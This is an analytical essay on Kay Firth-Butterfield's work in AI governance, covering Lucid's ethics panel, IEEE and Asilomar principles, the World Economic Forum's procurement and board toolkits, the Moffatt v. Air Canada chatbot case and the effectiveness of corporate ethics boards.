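# Kay Firth-Butterfield on the governance of AI

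## From the English bar to the first AI principles, 2011–2017

Kay Firth-Butterfield is an English lawyer who has worked on the governance of artificial intelligence for more than a decade. AI governance means the rules for building, selling and using AI systems, and the institutions that write those rules and check whether people follow them. She ran AI work at the World Economic Forum from 2017 to 2023 and now heads a consultancy, Good Tech Advisory. She works on what the field calls responsible AI, which means designing, buying and using AI with attention to safety, fairness, privacy and accountability. She came to it from human rights law, through a small company in Texas.

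Kay Firth-Butterfield first worked as a barrister, a lawyer who argues cases in court. Doughty Street Chambers, the London set of barristers where she is an associate, also lists her as a former judge, and CXOTalk's *Kay Firth-Butterfield, University of Texas, Austin* describes her as a part-time judge. After moving to the United States, she taught at St. Edward's University in Austin, took further degrees in law and international relations, and published two textbooks, *Human Rights and Human Trafficking* (2012) and, with Tina Miranda, *Laws on Human Trafficking* (2013).

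Firth-Butterfield became interested in AI in 2011, when she read the TIME article "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". It was about the singularity, a hypothetical point after which technological growth escapes human control. According to a summary by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the article projected that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2030 and that by 2045 the amount of artificial intelligence would be about a billion times the sum of all human intelligence. Firth-Butterfield told The Daily Texan, the University of Texas student newspaper, that the article made her wonder what humanity would look like if people dealt every day with a machine that powerful.

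In 2014 Firth-Butterfield was on the same flight as Michael Stewart, the chief executive of the Austin company Lucid, who was worried about the technology he was creating. She was then writing a human rights book with a chapter on people and AI, Stacey Ingram Kaleh reports in a profile for an Austin women's magazine. By the time they left the plane, Firth-Butterfield says, he had offered her a job setting up an ethics advisory panel.

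### Lucid and its ethics panel

Lucid sold access to Cyc, a database of common sense that the computer scientist Doug Lenat had been building since 1984. Lenat's staff typed in facts too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that a dropped apple falls, and software drew inferences from them. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes two uses. At the Cleveland Clinic, doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" and get candidates for a clinical study, with the reasoning behind each choice. In work for financial firms, the system flagged a possible case of insider dealing after it inferred that two people must know each other because an organisational chart showed they had once sat next to each other.

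Lucid claimed that its software searched the clinic's five million patient records 10,000 times faster than older methods, according to Xconomy's *Austin's Lucid Aims to Make Artificial Intelligence More Human*. Its hand-coded rules were already old-fashioned by 2016, when neural networks, which learn from large amounts of data, dominated the field. Even Gary Marcus, a New York University psychologist who was sympathetic to the project, told MIT Technology Review that Cyc had "a reputation for being unwieldy".

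Firth-Butterfield's panel was an early AI ethics board, a group that reviews an organisation's AI systems and advises on or approves their use. Its members included Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. She planned for about twelve members, including AI researchers, ethicists, lawyers, policymakers and representatives of groups that AI would affect, such as children. Only five members were active when Elektor's *Ethics Advisory Panel Guides AI into the World* (2016) covered a talk she gave in Cambridge.

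Her design was meant to keep the company from ignoring or underfunding a panel it paid for. The panel had its own budget, and its chief officer answered to the chairman of the board, not the chief executive. Elektor reports that the company set up the panel before settling its go-to-market strategy, so that it could get advice before making its sales plan. The panel also contributed to public debate with governments, academics and the rest of the industry.

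The panel had a right to advise the company, but nothing in Firth-Butterfield's description gave it a veto over a product or a customer. An independent reporting line is useful only to the extent that the chairman is willing to act on what is reported. Kaleh writes that Firth-Butterfield continually had to make the case for her work to business leaders and board members, and that colleagues left her out of meetings and media opportunities. Accounts from 2016 explain how the panel was meant to work but mention no case in which it changed a contract or turned a buyer away, so there is almost no evidence of its effect.

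Firth-Butterfield describes herself as the world's first chief AI ethics officer, and most of her official biographies repeat the claim. The IAPP more cautiously writes "first-known". The notice for her Cambridge lecture, *Lucid AI's Ethics Advisory Panel* (2016), gives her narrower title at the time, Chief Officer of the panel. Elektor said only that Lucid "may be the first" commercial AI company with such a panel.

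How Lucid ended is hard to establish, and even its start date is unclear. Xconomy dates the company to 2008, but MIT Technology Review still called it new in March 2016. By January 2017 Firth-Butterfield listed her affiliations as the University of Texas and AI-Austin, a local group working on practical uses of AI, and did not mention Lucid. Cycorp, Lenat's own company, now markets Cyc directly to businesses. The larger ambition for Cyc fared badly. According to an archival history quoted by Tsai (2025), Cyc took $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and its known commercial uses relied on standard methods.

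### Ethically Aligned Design

While still at Lucid, Firth-Butterfield became vice-chair of a global initiative at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems, the phrase its members came to prefer to "AI". The IEEE is the world's largest technical professional organisation, and its standards arm is responsible for Wi-Fi, among other things.

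More than a hundred people drafted the first version of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), which came out for public comment on 13 December. They worked in eight committees, on subjects including general principles, personal data, autonomous weapons and law. Each committee listed issues and offered "candidate recommendations" that were open to debate. Winfield (2016), who co-chaired the general principles committee, recalled that most of the meetings took place by phone on a very demanding timetable, with one gathering in The Hague at the end of August. The first version drew over two hundred pages of feedback. A second version, with five new sections, followed in December 2017 and drew three hundred pages more. The group dropped the word "candidate" only when it published the First Edition, which The Institute's *Ethically Aligned Design Report Offers Guidelines for AI* (2019) describes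 as the product of a three-year process. More than a thousand people had taken part by then.

The First Edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* lists Firth-Butterfield as vice-chair of the executive committee, which Raja Chatila chaired. John Havens was the executive director, and Winfield credited his energy for the speed of the first draft. Other people chaired the committees behind the individual chapters, including the one on law. The IAPP calls Firth-Butterfield one of the authors, which is fair as long as readers know there were many. She helped run the body that produced the text, but the acknowledgements do not show which passages, if any, she wrote.

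The First Edition has eight general principles. Engineers who follow them respect internationally recognised human rights and treat human well-being as a primary measure of success, ahead of profit or output. They give people access to their own data and control over who shares it. They produce evidence that a system works and suits its purpose, guard against misuse, and specify the knowledge and skill operators need. Accountability requires an "unambiguous rationale for all decisions made". The transparency principle is equally absolute: the basis of a particular decision "should always be discoverable".

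Cyc could have come close to meeting that last demand. It printed its chain of logic, and Elektor reported that Firth-Butterfield had told her Cambridge audience, "this enables us to check how it's thinking". Neural networks produce no such chain, so the leading systems of the day mostly lacked the transparency the principle called for. Companies could still release them without breaking any rule.

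This difference between soft law and binding law is central to much of her later career. Soft law consists of principles, standards and guidelines that set expectations but that no court or regulator enforces directly, while binding law consists of statutes, regulations and treaties that carry legal duties and penalties. *Ethically Aligned Design* is entirely soft law, since IEEE's terms let anyone adopt parts of it "at their discretion at any time". A thousand volunteers from different countries can write such a text in three years without waiting for any parliament, but the firms that most need it are free to ignore it.

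Soft law can become binding, however, when a buyer writes a technical standard into a contract, which a court will then enforce, or when a legislature refers to one in a statute. IEEE meant to take some of its principles part of the way there by developing standards, which give engineers steps to follow and auditors something to check rather than only an aspiration. By the First Edition it had fourteen standards projects under development, numbered P7000 to P7013. P7000 sets out a process for dealing with ethical concerns while a system is still being designed. P7001, which grew out of the general principles committee, covers the transparency of autonomous systems, P7002 covers data privacy, and P7003 covers algorithmic bias.

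The First Edition also recommended binding law. It called on governments to "regulate to ensure public safety and responsible system design", and to work with industry to identify the decisions that people should never hand over to machines. It said less than the 2016 draft on the most contentious subjects. The draft had a section on autonomous weapons and another on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The superintelligence section warned that retrofitting safety into more capable systems might be difficult. Neither section appeared in the First Edition, an omission IEEE attributed to timing.

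### The Asilomar principles

A few weeks after the first IEEE draft appeared, Firth-Butterfield attended a conference at Asilomar in California. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks, organised it to find out whether AI researchers and companies shared any view of how to manage the technology. Six years after the conference, the institute published the open letter asking for a pause in training the largest AI systems.

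The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were chosen. Staff collected opinions from existing reports, condensed them into draft principles and surveyed the attendees before they arrived. At the conference, small groups debated a revised list, adding new principles and sometimes writing several competing versions of an old one. The organisers then polled everyone on every version and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

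A threshold that high keeps out eccentric ideas, but it also favors wording that people can accept for incompatible reasons. The nineteenth principle, for example, advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, backed it because he thought safety work should assume that AI will become maximally capable. Dan Weld of the University of Washington also agreed with it, but complained that it seemed to imply superhuman AI was close, which he considered a distraction from job losses and terrorism. Both men signed, but their agreement gives legislators very little guidance.

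Other principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are worded more firmly but are no more specific. The seventh is that it should be possible to find out why an AI system caused harm. The eighteenth is that states should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, but the text does not explain how. Like the IEEE document, the list is not binding, and its page now shows 5,720 signatures.

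Firth-Butterfield was one of many participants. Her chambers accurately describes her as a member of the group that met to create the principles, but this does not mean she wrote them. Her reasons for signing were practical. In Future of Life Institute's *Kay Firth-Butterfield Interview* she said she was looking for ways to put such discussions to use, through standards at IEEE and local projects in Austin. Her greatest fear about autonomous weapons was that police forces would use them at home. When asked about aligning AI with human values, she answered only "Yes!"

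Firth-Butterfield's one correction was to the order of the clauses in the privacy principle. The principle first gives people a right to see and control their own data, then gives the reason, which is how much AI systems can extract from it. She would have put the reason first, but the published principle keeps the original order. She also thought that people should be able to choose when to sell their data, and that society should encourage them to share it for public health.

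### Texas, and the move to the Forum

During this committee work, she was also an adjunct professor at the University of Texas School of Law. She taught a course on law and policy for AI with Derek Jinks, a law professor who also joined the Lucid panel. Kaleh calls the course one of the first of its kind. She co-founded a consortium there on the law and ethics of AI and robotics, and the IEEE initiative chose the university for its June 2017 meeting. She later returned as a senior research fellow.

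Sources disagree about who founded AI Global, an Austin non-profit later renamed Responsible AI Institute, and when. TIME says that Firth-Butterfield co-founded it in 2016, and the World Economic Forum's *Kay Firth-Butterfield* also calls her a co-founder. A press release from the institute gives the year as 2017 and lists only organisations as founders: the University of Texas at Austin, USAA, Anthem, CognitiveScale and the Saxena Foundation. The institute's chairman, Manoj Saxena, has written on its site that he founded it. Firth-Butterfield may have acted for the university, which would reconcile some of these accounts, but this is a guess.

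The Responsible AI Institute builds tools for organisations that make or buy AI. According to its *What's in a Name?*, it was testing a certification mark for AI systems when it changed its name. The mark was another attempt to turn principles into something an outsider can check. In February 2025 the Responsible AI Institute (2025) announced that it was expanding beyond policy advocacy into AI-driven tools, verification and benchmarking.

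In 2017 the World Economic Forum recruited her to lead its work on AI. The Forum is the Geneva-based organisation behind the annual meetings in Davos. Member companies provide much of its funding, and it has no power to make law, so the guidance she went on to produce there was soft law as well, though with governments and large companies in the room. Her main posts and honours since then are these:

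- 2017 to April 2023: head of AI at the World Economic Forum.
- 2023: chief executive of the Centre for Trustworthy Technology, part of the Forum's network of centres on new technologies.
- From 2023: chief executive of Good Tech Advisory, which advises companies and governments on using AI.
- February 2024: TIME100 Impact Award, for her work on AI governance.

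## How the World Economic Forum's voluntary guidance was made and used

In 2018, about a year after joining the Forum, Kay Firth-Butterfield argued that standards would govern AI better than new laws. The headline of the interview, Business Insider's *This former judge is heading the World Economic Forum's approach to AI*, presents her as calling regulation "unlikely", but she was mostly recommending standards rather than predicting that governments wouldn't regulate.

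Her main reason was speed. She told Business Insider that AI was "running fast" and governance had to keep up. Governments and industries can write and revise a standard much sooner than a parliament can pass a law. Her second reason was that governments buy so much that the standards they set for their own purchases influence what companies build for everyone. She wanted standards that would reduce bias, protect privacy, let people understand how algorithms work, and make clear who is legally accountable for harm. But she thought governments would probably need formal regulation to protect children, disabled people and the elderly.

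Firth-Butterfield's argument is weak on legal accountability, because a standard cannot by itself make anyone liable for harm. It is strongest where governments are buying, since they can write a standard into the contract. The Forum's work on procurement, the process of specifying, selecting and buying a product, became one of its most widely copied AI projects.

### The drafting method

The Forum set out to help officials who wanted to buy AI but had little experience of doing so. It brought in fellows, on loan from governments and companies, to work with its own staff. The fellows ran workshops and interviews, drafted guidelines with the participants, and tried them out with one government. The Forum then published the result for other governments to adapt.

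The UK was the first partner. According to VentureBeat's *U.K., Salesforce, and World Economic Forum debut AI procurement guidelines for governments* (2019), the group presented its draft in September 2019 after about ten months of work. When the full guidelines launched in June 2020, the World Economic Forum (2020) counted 15 other countries and more than 150 people among its collaborators. It hoped governments would test the guidelines over the next six months. Eddan Katz, who led the project, told Global Government Forum (*UK government to test AI procurement guidelines*) that new policies might follow once governments had widely adopted such standards.

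The World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020) lists five lead authors. Besides Katz, they were a fellow from the UK government's Office for AI, a fellow from the consultancy Deloitte, a student fellow from McGill University, and a director of government affairs at Splunk, which sells data software. Firth-Butterfield, who headed the team and spoke for the project at its launch, is not listed. In 2022 she co-signed the foreword to a follow-up paper on Brazil.

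### One purchase under the guidelines

The UK government published its own shorter version, *Guidelines for AI procurement*, for central government departments. Both versions contain ten guidelines, and the British one also divides a purchase into four stages. Suppose a transport department wants software to sort applications for disabled parking permits, so that staff can approve the clear cases quickly.

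In the planning stage, the department forms a team of permit officials, data specialists and commercial staff. The team looks at the data first. If the department has no usable record of past applications, the project should stop there. Otherwise, the team checks the record for bias. Caseworkers may, for example, have refused people with less visible disabilities too often, and software trained on their decisions would probably do the same. The team then writes an impact assessment, which covers the public benefit, the possible harms and the system's lifetime cost, and sets points at which managers can cancel the project. It also talks to a range of suppliers, taking care not to give any of them an advantage.

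The riskier the project, the more checking it needs. The World Economic Forum's workbook for buyers has eight questions about risk, including whether the data is sensitive and whether a person needs to validate the results. A spam filter would be low risk. The workbook lists permit decisions among the areas that need extra care, and the applications contain medical details, so this department would want a person to check the software's output and an explanation of how the software produced it.

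The department then publishes an invitation to tender that describes the problem, slow permits, and leaves suppliers free to propose something other than AI. The department discloses the known flaws in the data and asks bidders how they would handle them. Bidders also have to explain what kind of model they use, where its training data came from and what its limits are. The department asks for a system whose results its own staff can interpret, so that a rival supplier could take it over later and the first supplier would find it harder to lock the department in. The invitation also covers who will own any new software and who will bear which risks.

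When bids arrive, the department asks for evidence of good practice, because any bidder can claim to care about fairness. It wants each supplier to give examples of how it has applied its ethics policy, say what level of performance it considers acceptable, and describe the conditions under which it has tested the model. The team also reviews the skills and diversity of the people who would do the work.

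After signing the contract, the department keeps testing the system, since some faults appear only in use. It trains the permit staff, gives them an easy way to report misuse, and keeps logs that let an auditor reconstruct what happened. The contract also has to cover the end of the system's life, including what happens to the data.

The guidelines alone compel the department to do very little of this. It must obey procurement, data protection and equality law, but those laws would apply anyway. It could skip the separate AI impact assessment without penalty under the guidelines. But a supplier that signs a contract with an audit clause has to allow the audit. A person whose application the software wrongly rejects is in the weakest position, because the workbook prompts buyers to ask for a way to appeal but applicants cannot use the guidelines to insist on one.

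### What the pilots reported

In the UK, the business department and the Food Standards Agency used the guidelines in procurements. The Forum's launch announcement doesn't include the results, what they bought, or how the guidelines changed the purchases. The workbook has much more on the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which supervises the 23,000 garages that carry out Britain's annual vehicle safety test. The agency had asked suppliers for a better way to target its inspections and realised what AI could do only when it read their bids. The resulting model grouped garages by their behaviour, such as how long their tests took and what time of day they did them, and gave each a risk score. Examiners' preparation time for enforcement visits fell by 50%, and disciplinary action against garages increased.

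These are good results for the software but weak evidence for the guidelines. The launch announcement does not include the agency among the bodies that used the guidelines in a procurement, so the case may be an existing project that was matched to them afterwards. *Procurement guidelines for smart sustainable cities*, from the United Nations initiative U4SSC, has since presented the case more strongly, as the agency's finding that it had implemented most of the Forum's guidelines successfully.

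The pilots elsewhere are more useful for showing what went wrong. India's patent office required bidders' models to be 75% accurate but did not define accuracy or supply the historical data needed to train them. It dropped the requirement after bidders complained. Dubai's electricity and water authority took five months to choose a supplier for a chatbot that would answer executives' questions about company data. It thought this too slow and created a faster process, with a committee, templates and a list of pre-approved suppliers. Bahrain already had such a list for cloud computing, but it was still incomplete, which made it harder to give all suppliers a fair chance. Approving suppliers in advance can save a buyer time, but it conflicts with the guidelines' aim of opening the market to newcomers.

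The World Economic Forum's *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022) describes two pilots that Brazil ran in 2021. São Paulo's metro wanted cameras and sensors on trains to find track faults, which had caused 1,840 minutes of disruption in four years. The Forum's partner centre in Brazil adapted a Canadian questionnaire into what the Forum calls the country's first algorithmic impact assessment, and the metro published it with the tender. The other pilot was at Hospital das Clínicas, the country's largest health complex. Most of the effort there went into connecting more than 60 separate IT systems, which the hospital had to do before it could make much use of AI, whether it bought or built the software.

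The 2022 paper says the central claim, that government purchasing can shape the AI market, needs more evidence. It also identifies a large gap in the approach, since guidance for buyers does not reach systems that governments build themselves. Of 44 AI tools that researchers found in Brazil's public sector, at least 33 were built in-house, as were 84 of 142 in a survey of US federal agencies. The paper proposes indicators for future pilots, such as the number of workshops, risk assessments and media publications, but none of them measures whether the systems treat people more fairly or make fewer mistakes.

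### Guidance or law?

TIME reported that Firth-Butterfield's work advising the UK and Brazil "made its way into law". TIME named no statute, and the procurement project did not produce one in either country. The British document is guidance for people who already have to follow procurement law. The UK government's later policy note *PPN 02/24 Improving transparency of AI use in procurement* describes it as joint guidance with the Forum, and *PPN 017 Improving transparency of AI use in procurement* cites it when telling commercial teams to "take note" of existing guidance. In Brazil the results were a guide for public buyers and the metro's tender documents. The British result could fairly be called government policy, but "law" is too strong for either country's result.

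The guidelines have also aged. The UK government's page for them lists no update since 8 June 2020, although the Forum called its own version "a living document". The UK guidelines refer to procurement regulations from 2015, which the Procurement Act 2023 has replaced. Much of the advice is about systems that a supplier builds or adapts with a department's own data, but departments now often pay for continuing access to a general-purpose model that a company runs elsewhere. Firth-Butterfield had argued that standards would be more flexible than law, but standards also need revising to stay current.

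### Facial recognition and children

The Forum took a similar approach to facial recognition, starting with a fairly mild use. Its framework of early 2020 covered passengers who board a plane or train by showing their face to a camera. The Forum and its French partners wrote principles, including consent and an alternative for anyone who declines, along with design advice and a self-assessment questionnaire. Narita airport, near Tokyo, tested the questionnaire. The partners and the Forum also planned an audit by AFNOR, the French standards body. An outside audit is a stronger check than self-assessment, but the framework gave no one the power to impose one on an airport.

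Police use is harder, because investigators do not ask a suspect for consent. In October 2021 the Forum published a framework for criminal investigations with the police organisation INTERPOL, the UN crime research institute UNICRI and the Dutch police. Under its principles, police should use the technology only where it is necessary and proportionate, and a trained person should review possible matches. Police agencies in several countries tested the framework's questionnaire before the partners issued a revised version in November 2022. The questionnaire can reveal missing procedures, but it relies on police to assess themselves and cannot establish how often the technology leads officers to the wrong person.

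Firth-Butterfield had expected governments to need formal regulation for some groups, including children. She worried in 2018 that a series of AI toys might record everything a child said from first words to adulthood. She opposed banning AI from toys and classrooms, however, telling TIME that children will need to use it at work. The Forum's own work on AI and children was voluntary. Through a project called Generation AI, it worked with UNICEF on how AI affects children, and from 2021 its Smart Toy Awards recognised toys that use AI responsibly. Such awards may encourage careful companies, but a company that sells recordings of children has no reason to enter.

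Her team also wrote toolkits for boards, executives and human resources departments. Its other main projects were these:

| Project | Partner | Instrument | Legal force | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reimagining Regulation for the Age of AI (2020) | New Zealand government | White paper on ways to regulate AI | None | Designed as a national pilot |
| Self-assessment guide to Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework (2020) | Singapore's data protection and media regulators | Questions for companies about their own AI systems | Voluntary | More than 60 organisations contributed, which shows consultation, not use |
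| Chatbots RESET (2020) | Health companies and governments | Principles for medical chatbots | None | Pilot work in Rwanda |
| Positive AI Economic Futures (2021) | The computer scientist Stuart Russell and other experts | Report on desirable economic futures | None | Contains no rules to apply |
| Global AI Action Alliance (2021) | Companies, governments and non-profits | Coalition | None | Certification programme with the Responsible AI Institute |

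### Critics and defenders

Critics of multistakeholder rule-making, in which companies, governments, academics and civil society draft together, worry that the companies have the most influence. The procurement toolkit gives this worry some support. Two of its five lead authors came from companies that sell to governments. Its named contributors include staff from Google, Salesforce and Deloitte, but nobody from a trade union, consumer group or civil liberties organisation. One of the workbook's five case studies draws on Splunk's experience and explains how an agency can add AI to an existing supplier's product without a separate procurement. The companies clearly influenced the guidelines, but the guidelines also contain demands that suppliers tend to dislike, such as open standards, royalty-free licences and a right to reverse-engineer obsolete systems.

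A broader objection is that voluntary guidance delays binding rules. According to *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), many organisations developed internal guidance and then cited it as a reason not to legislate. Critics call this "ethics washing" when the principles improve a company's image without changing its conduct. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) notes that Google still favoured self-regulation and co-regulation in 2019. Firth-Butterfield's position in 2018 was therefore convenient for the industry, though that does not make it insincere or wrong. The 2021 primer supports mandatory rules alongside voluntary codes, which it says can improve an organisation's culture.

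Defenders reply that soft law is quick, crosses borders and can have consequences. The procurement guidelines support the first two points. The Forum and its partners produced them in about a year and a half, and public bodies in five countries had run pilots by 2022. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* illustrates the third point with stem cell research, where scientists who want to publish in leading journals must show that they followed agreed standards. Governments have similar power over companies that want contracts, so procurement was a sensible choice by the defenders' own reasoning. But the UK let its buyers ignore the guidelines, so a supplier faced these conditions only when an individual buyer imposed them.

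In *Transitioning From Ideas to Action*, Gutierrez (2021) identifies this reliance on aligned incentives as the most cited weakness of soft law. He belonged to the Arizona State University team that, as Tech Monitor reported, found 634 AI soft-law programmes from 2001 to 2019, about 90% of them created in the last three years of that period. Having so many programmes is also a problem. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes overlapping and competing schemes that raise compliance costs because companies have to show that they meet several of them.

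*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 101 instruments and treats a recommendation as enforceable only if the body that issued it has enforcement powers. Only 32 recommendations qualified, equal to 8% of what the study calls positive provisions. The Forum has no enforcement powers, so none of its recommendations could qualify unless a regulator adopted them. The study nevertheless finds that these jurisdictions rely on soft law more than on any other kind of instrument.

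## Oversight inside organisations and AI literacy

No outside body enforces voluntary guidance, so it works only if somebody inside the organisation applies it. While Kay Firth-Butterfield headed the Forum's AI work, it published toolkits for the people best placed to apply such guidance: company directors in January 2020, human resources departments in December 2021 and senior executives in January 2022.

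### Toolkits for directors, recruiters and executives

Firth-Butterfield told Fortune (2019) that directors needed a toolkit because many boards were making decisions about AI without understanding it. Directors oversee the executives who run a company, and the World Economic Forum's *Empowering AI Leadership* reflects that role, with modules on subjects directors already handle, such as risk, audit and brand. Ana Rollán of the bank BBVA led the project, working with fellows from companies including Accenture and IBM.

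The most practical part is a worksheet in *Governance*, the World Economic Forum's governance module. Directors list everything the company does with AI, check whether anyone oversees each activity, and assign it to an ethics board, a committee of directors or an executive. They mark each assignment D if the person or group makes decisions, A if it approves them, O if it reviews decisions others have approved, and C if it gives non-binding advice.

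Suppose a bank wants software to score loan applicants. The chief risk officer might get the D and the directors' risk committee the O. If the ethics board gets an A, the software cannot go live without its approval, but if it gets a C, the chief risk officer can hear its objections and launch anyway. Under the toolkit, the company decides whether to have an ethics board at all and which letter to give it. The toolkit prompts directors to check that such a board would be independent of commercial interests, and lists the panel Firth-Butterfield ran at Lucid as an example.

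Forbes' *The World Economic Forum Jumps On the Artificial Intelligence Bandwagon* (2020) called the toolkit "high level", which suits directors because their oversight is broad but shallow. The description fits the introduction better than the worksheet, which covers details such as whistleblower channels and fallback plans for system failures.

Recruiters usually buy software from a vendor, so they have the narrower problem of judging the vendor's claims. Matissa Hollister of McGill University was the lead author of the World Economic Forum's *Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence for Human Resources* (2021), which sets out a method for buyers. The buyer first forms a team that includes lawyers, the staff who do the task now, and employee representatives such as trade unions. The team finds out what the software predicts and where its training data came from. A hiring tool that Amazon later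 abandoned favoured men, partly because most of the past employees in its training data were men.

The team then rates the risk. A chatbot that schedules interviews needs less scrutiny than software that screens candidates, and Hollister strongly advises against leaving any high-stakes decision to software alone. US federal agencies provide one check for bias. If 50 of 100 male applicants pass a screen but only 35 of 100 female applicants do, the women's rate is 70% of the men's. A ratio below 80% counts as initial evidence of discrimination, though passing the test does not protect an employer from a claim. After launch, the company audits a sample of decisions, including what the recruiter did with each recommendation, since some people accept whatever the software suggests and others ignore it.

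The toolkit's contributors included a worker privacy lawyer from the Center for Democracy and Technology and people from five firms that sell AI to human resources departments, among them Eightfold and Pymetrics. The toolkit warns buyers against vendors who will not explain their systems.

The executives' toolkit is the least definite. According to the World Economic Forum's *C-Suite Toolkit Helps Executives Navigate the Artificial Intelligence Landscape* (2022), its questions cover strategy, organisational change, risk and ethics. Sarkar and Evgeniou (2022), in *Artificial intelligence*, argue that good questions can matter as much as answers on a subject this complex. That is reasonable for strategy but less so for accountability. INSEAD Knowledge's *AI*, an article about the toolkit, raises but does not answer the question of who is responsible when a diagnostic system's error leads to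 the wrong treatment, which a hospital needs to settle before it starts using the system.

### Her measures for organisations, and the Air Canada case

By January 2026 Firth-Butterfield was more prescriptive. She gave the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights a list of measures she was working on with companies, mostly insurers, banks, retailers and others that use AI built elsewhere:

- An independent advisory board reviews AI systems before use and oversees their performance.
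- A senior executive is responsible for the organisation's use of AI.
- The board of directors includes specialists in responsible AI.
- The organisation writes down what performance is acceptable and what is not.
- Users and developers receive proper training.
- Checks are continuous, instead of periodic.
- The organisation constrains its AI agents, meaning systems that carry out a task through a series of actions with little human direction.

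She also wanted organisations to buy AI carefully, tell people when they are dealing with it and, where an older kind would do, avoid generative AI, which produces text or images on request. She warned about unconstrained agents, saying that Air Canada had already been in court.

The case was *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022 Jake Moffatt used the airline's website to look for flights from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. According to the site's chatbot, customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. The chatbot linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the difference within the 90 days. An Air Canada employee later conceded that the chatbot's words were misleading, but the airline still refused to pay.

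Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

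The written performance limit is the measure most likely to have caught the error. Air Canada could have specified that the chatbot must never give a refund rule that differs from the published policy, then tested it before launch with questions about every special fare. An advisory board could have insisted on that test, but its members would have been unlikely to find one wrong sentence about bereavement fares themselves. Staff who regularly compared a sample of answers with the fare rules would probably have spotted it too, though perhaps not before Moffatt asked. The responsible executive might have settled the complaint for a few hundred dollars once the airline knew the answer was wrong. A specialist on the board of directors would have been too removed from daily operations to help, and telling Moffatt that the chatbot was a machine would not have helped either.

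The Air Canada case is a weaker example of an unconstrained agent, because the customer-service chatbot answered a question but did not book the ticket or decide the refund. Firth-Butterfield, a barrister, may have had the legal sense of "agent" in mind, since Air Canada argued that it was not liable for statements by its agents. The error may not have involved generative AI. Moffatt used the chatbot before ChatGPT's release, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. If it was following an outdated script, Firth-Butterfield's advice to prefer older kinds of AI would not have prevented the mistake.

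### Do ethics boards work?

Companies have been setting up AI ethics boards for about a decade, with mixed results. Google announced an advisory council of eight outsiders on 26 March 2019. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned, and Google closed the council nine days after announcing it.

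The council collapsed because of the choice of its members, but it also had no power to block anything. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* treats binding authority as one of the main choices a company must make, along with the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership and resources. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, while Microsoft's Aether committee only advises the company's leaders.

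Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, shows how much influence an advisory board can have. Its ethics board advised against face recognition on body cameras in 2019, and the company agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop the drones anyway. Nine members publicly resigned, and Axon paused the project. Because the board had no veto, its members could influence that decision only by resigning, which ended their role as advisers.

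Defenders of ethics boards argue that a board is worth having when it can stop a deployment. *AI in the Boardroom* (2023), guidance from the UK's Institute of Directors, recommends a diverse committee from across the business with the power to veto. *How boards can gain from uncertainty*, from the Swiss business school IMD, argues, however, that no business can give a veto to an advisory board made up largely of external figures. It adds that the company usually pays those members, which may make them reluctant to criticise it.

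The two positions differ less than they seem to, because the IoD has a committee of insiders in mind. Insiders can hold a veto more easily than outsiders, but they may hesitate to use it because they have careers to protect. Meta's board is one possible compromise, since the company has bound itself to outsiders' rulings on a narrow subject. A hospital could similarly require an outside board's approval only for systems that affect treatment. Firth-Butterfield told Parliament that advisory boards should be independent and review systems before use, but she did not say whether they should be able to block them. Without that power, the boards in her first measure could turn out like Google's council.

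Recent surveys suggest that directors talk about AI more than their companies check it. EqualAI (2026), a non-profit, reports that 62% of directors set aside time for AI at full board meetings. In a survey of ethics and compliance leaders by Ethisphere, a company that rates corporate ethics programmes, only 10% felt very prepared for an inquiry into their organisation's use of AI. Just 28% had any monitoring or auditing of AI tools, and 13% required staff to document AI-assisted work. Ethisphere sells help with such problems, but its results fit the IoD's 2022 finding that 80% of boards had no process for auditing their use of AI. BSI, the British standards body, finds little evidence that organisations consistently assign clear responsibility for AI.

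Firth-Butterfield's third measure, adding an expert to the board, may not change much. MSCI's *Enhancing AI Governance From Director Expertise to Board Effectiveness* also considers whether the expert is independent of management, has enough time, is motivated to protect investors and holds a formal role on the board. An AI specialist with five other directorships and no committee seat would satisfy the measure but have little influence.

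### Training, trust and hospitals

Firth-Butterfield puts at least as much weight on ordinary staff. AI literacy, as she uses the term, has little to do with programming. She told MIT Sloan Management Review that people do not know how their car's airbags work but know that switching them off could be disastrous. She wants schools to teach when using AI might harm learning, and employers to train everyone. At the parliamentary hearing, Baroness Kennedy raised the case of a police chief who had acted on information about a football match that never took place. Firth-Butterfield replied that everybody needs training to doubt the answers from ChatGPT and similar systems.

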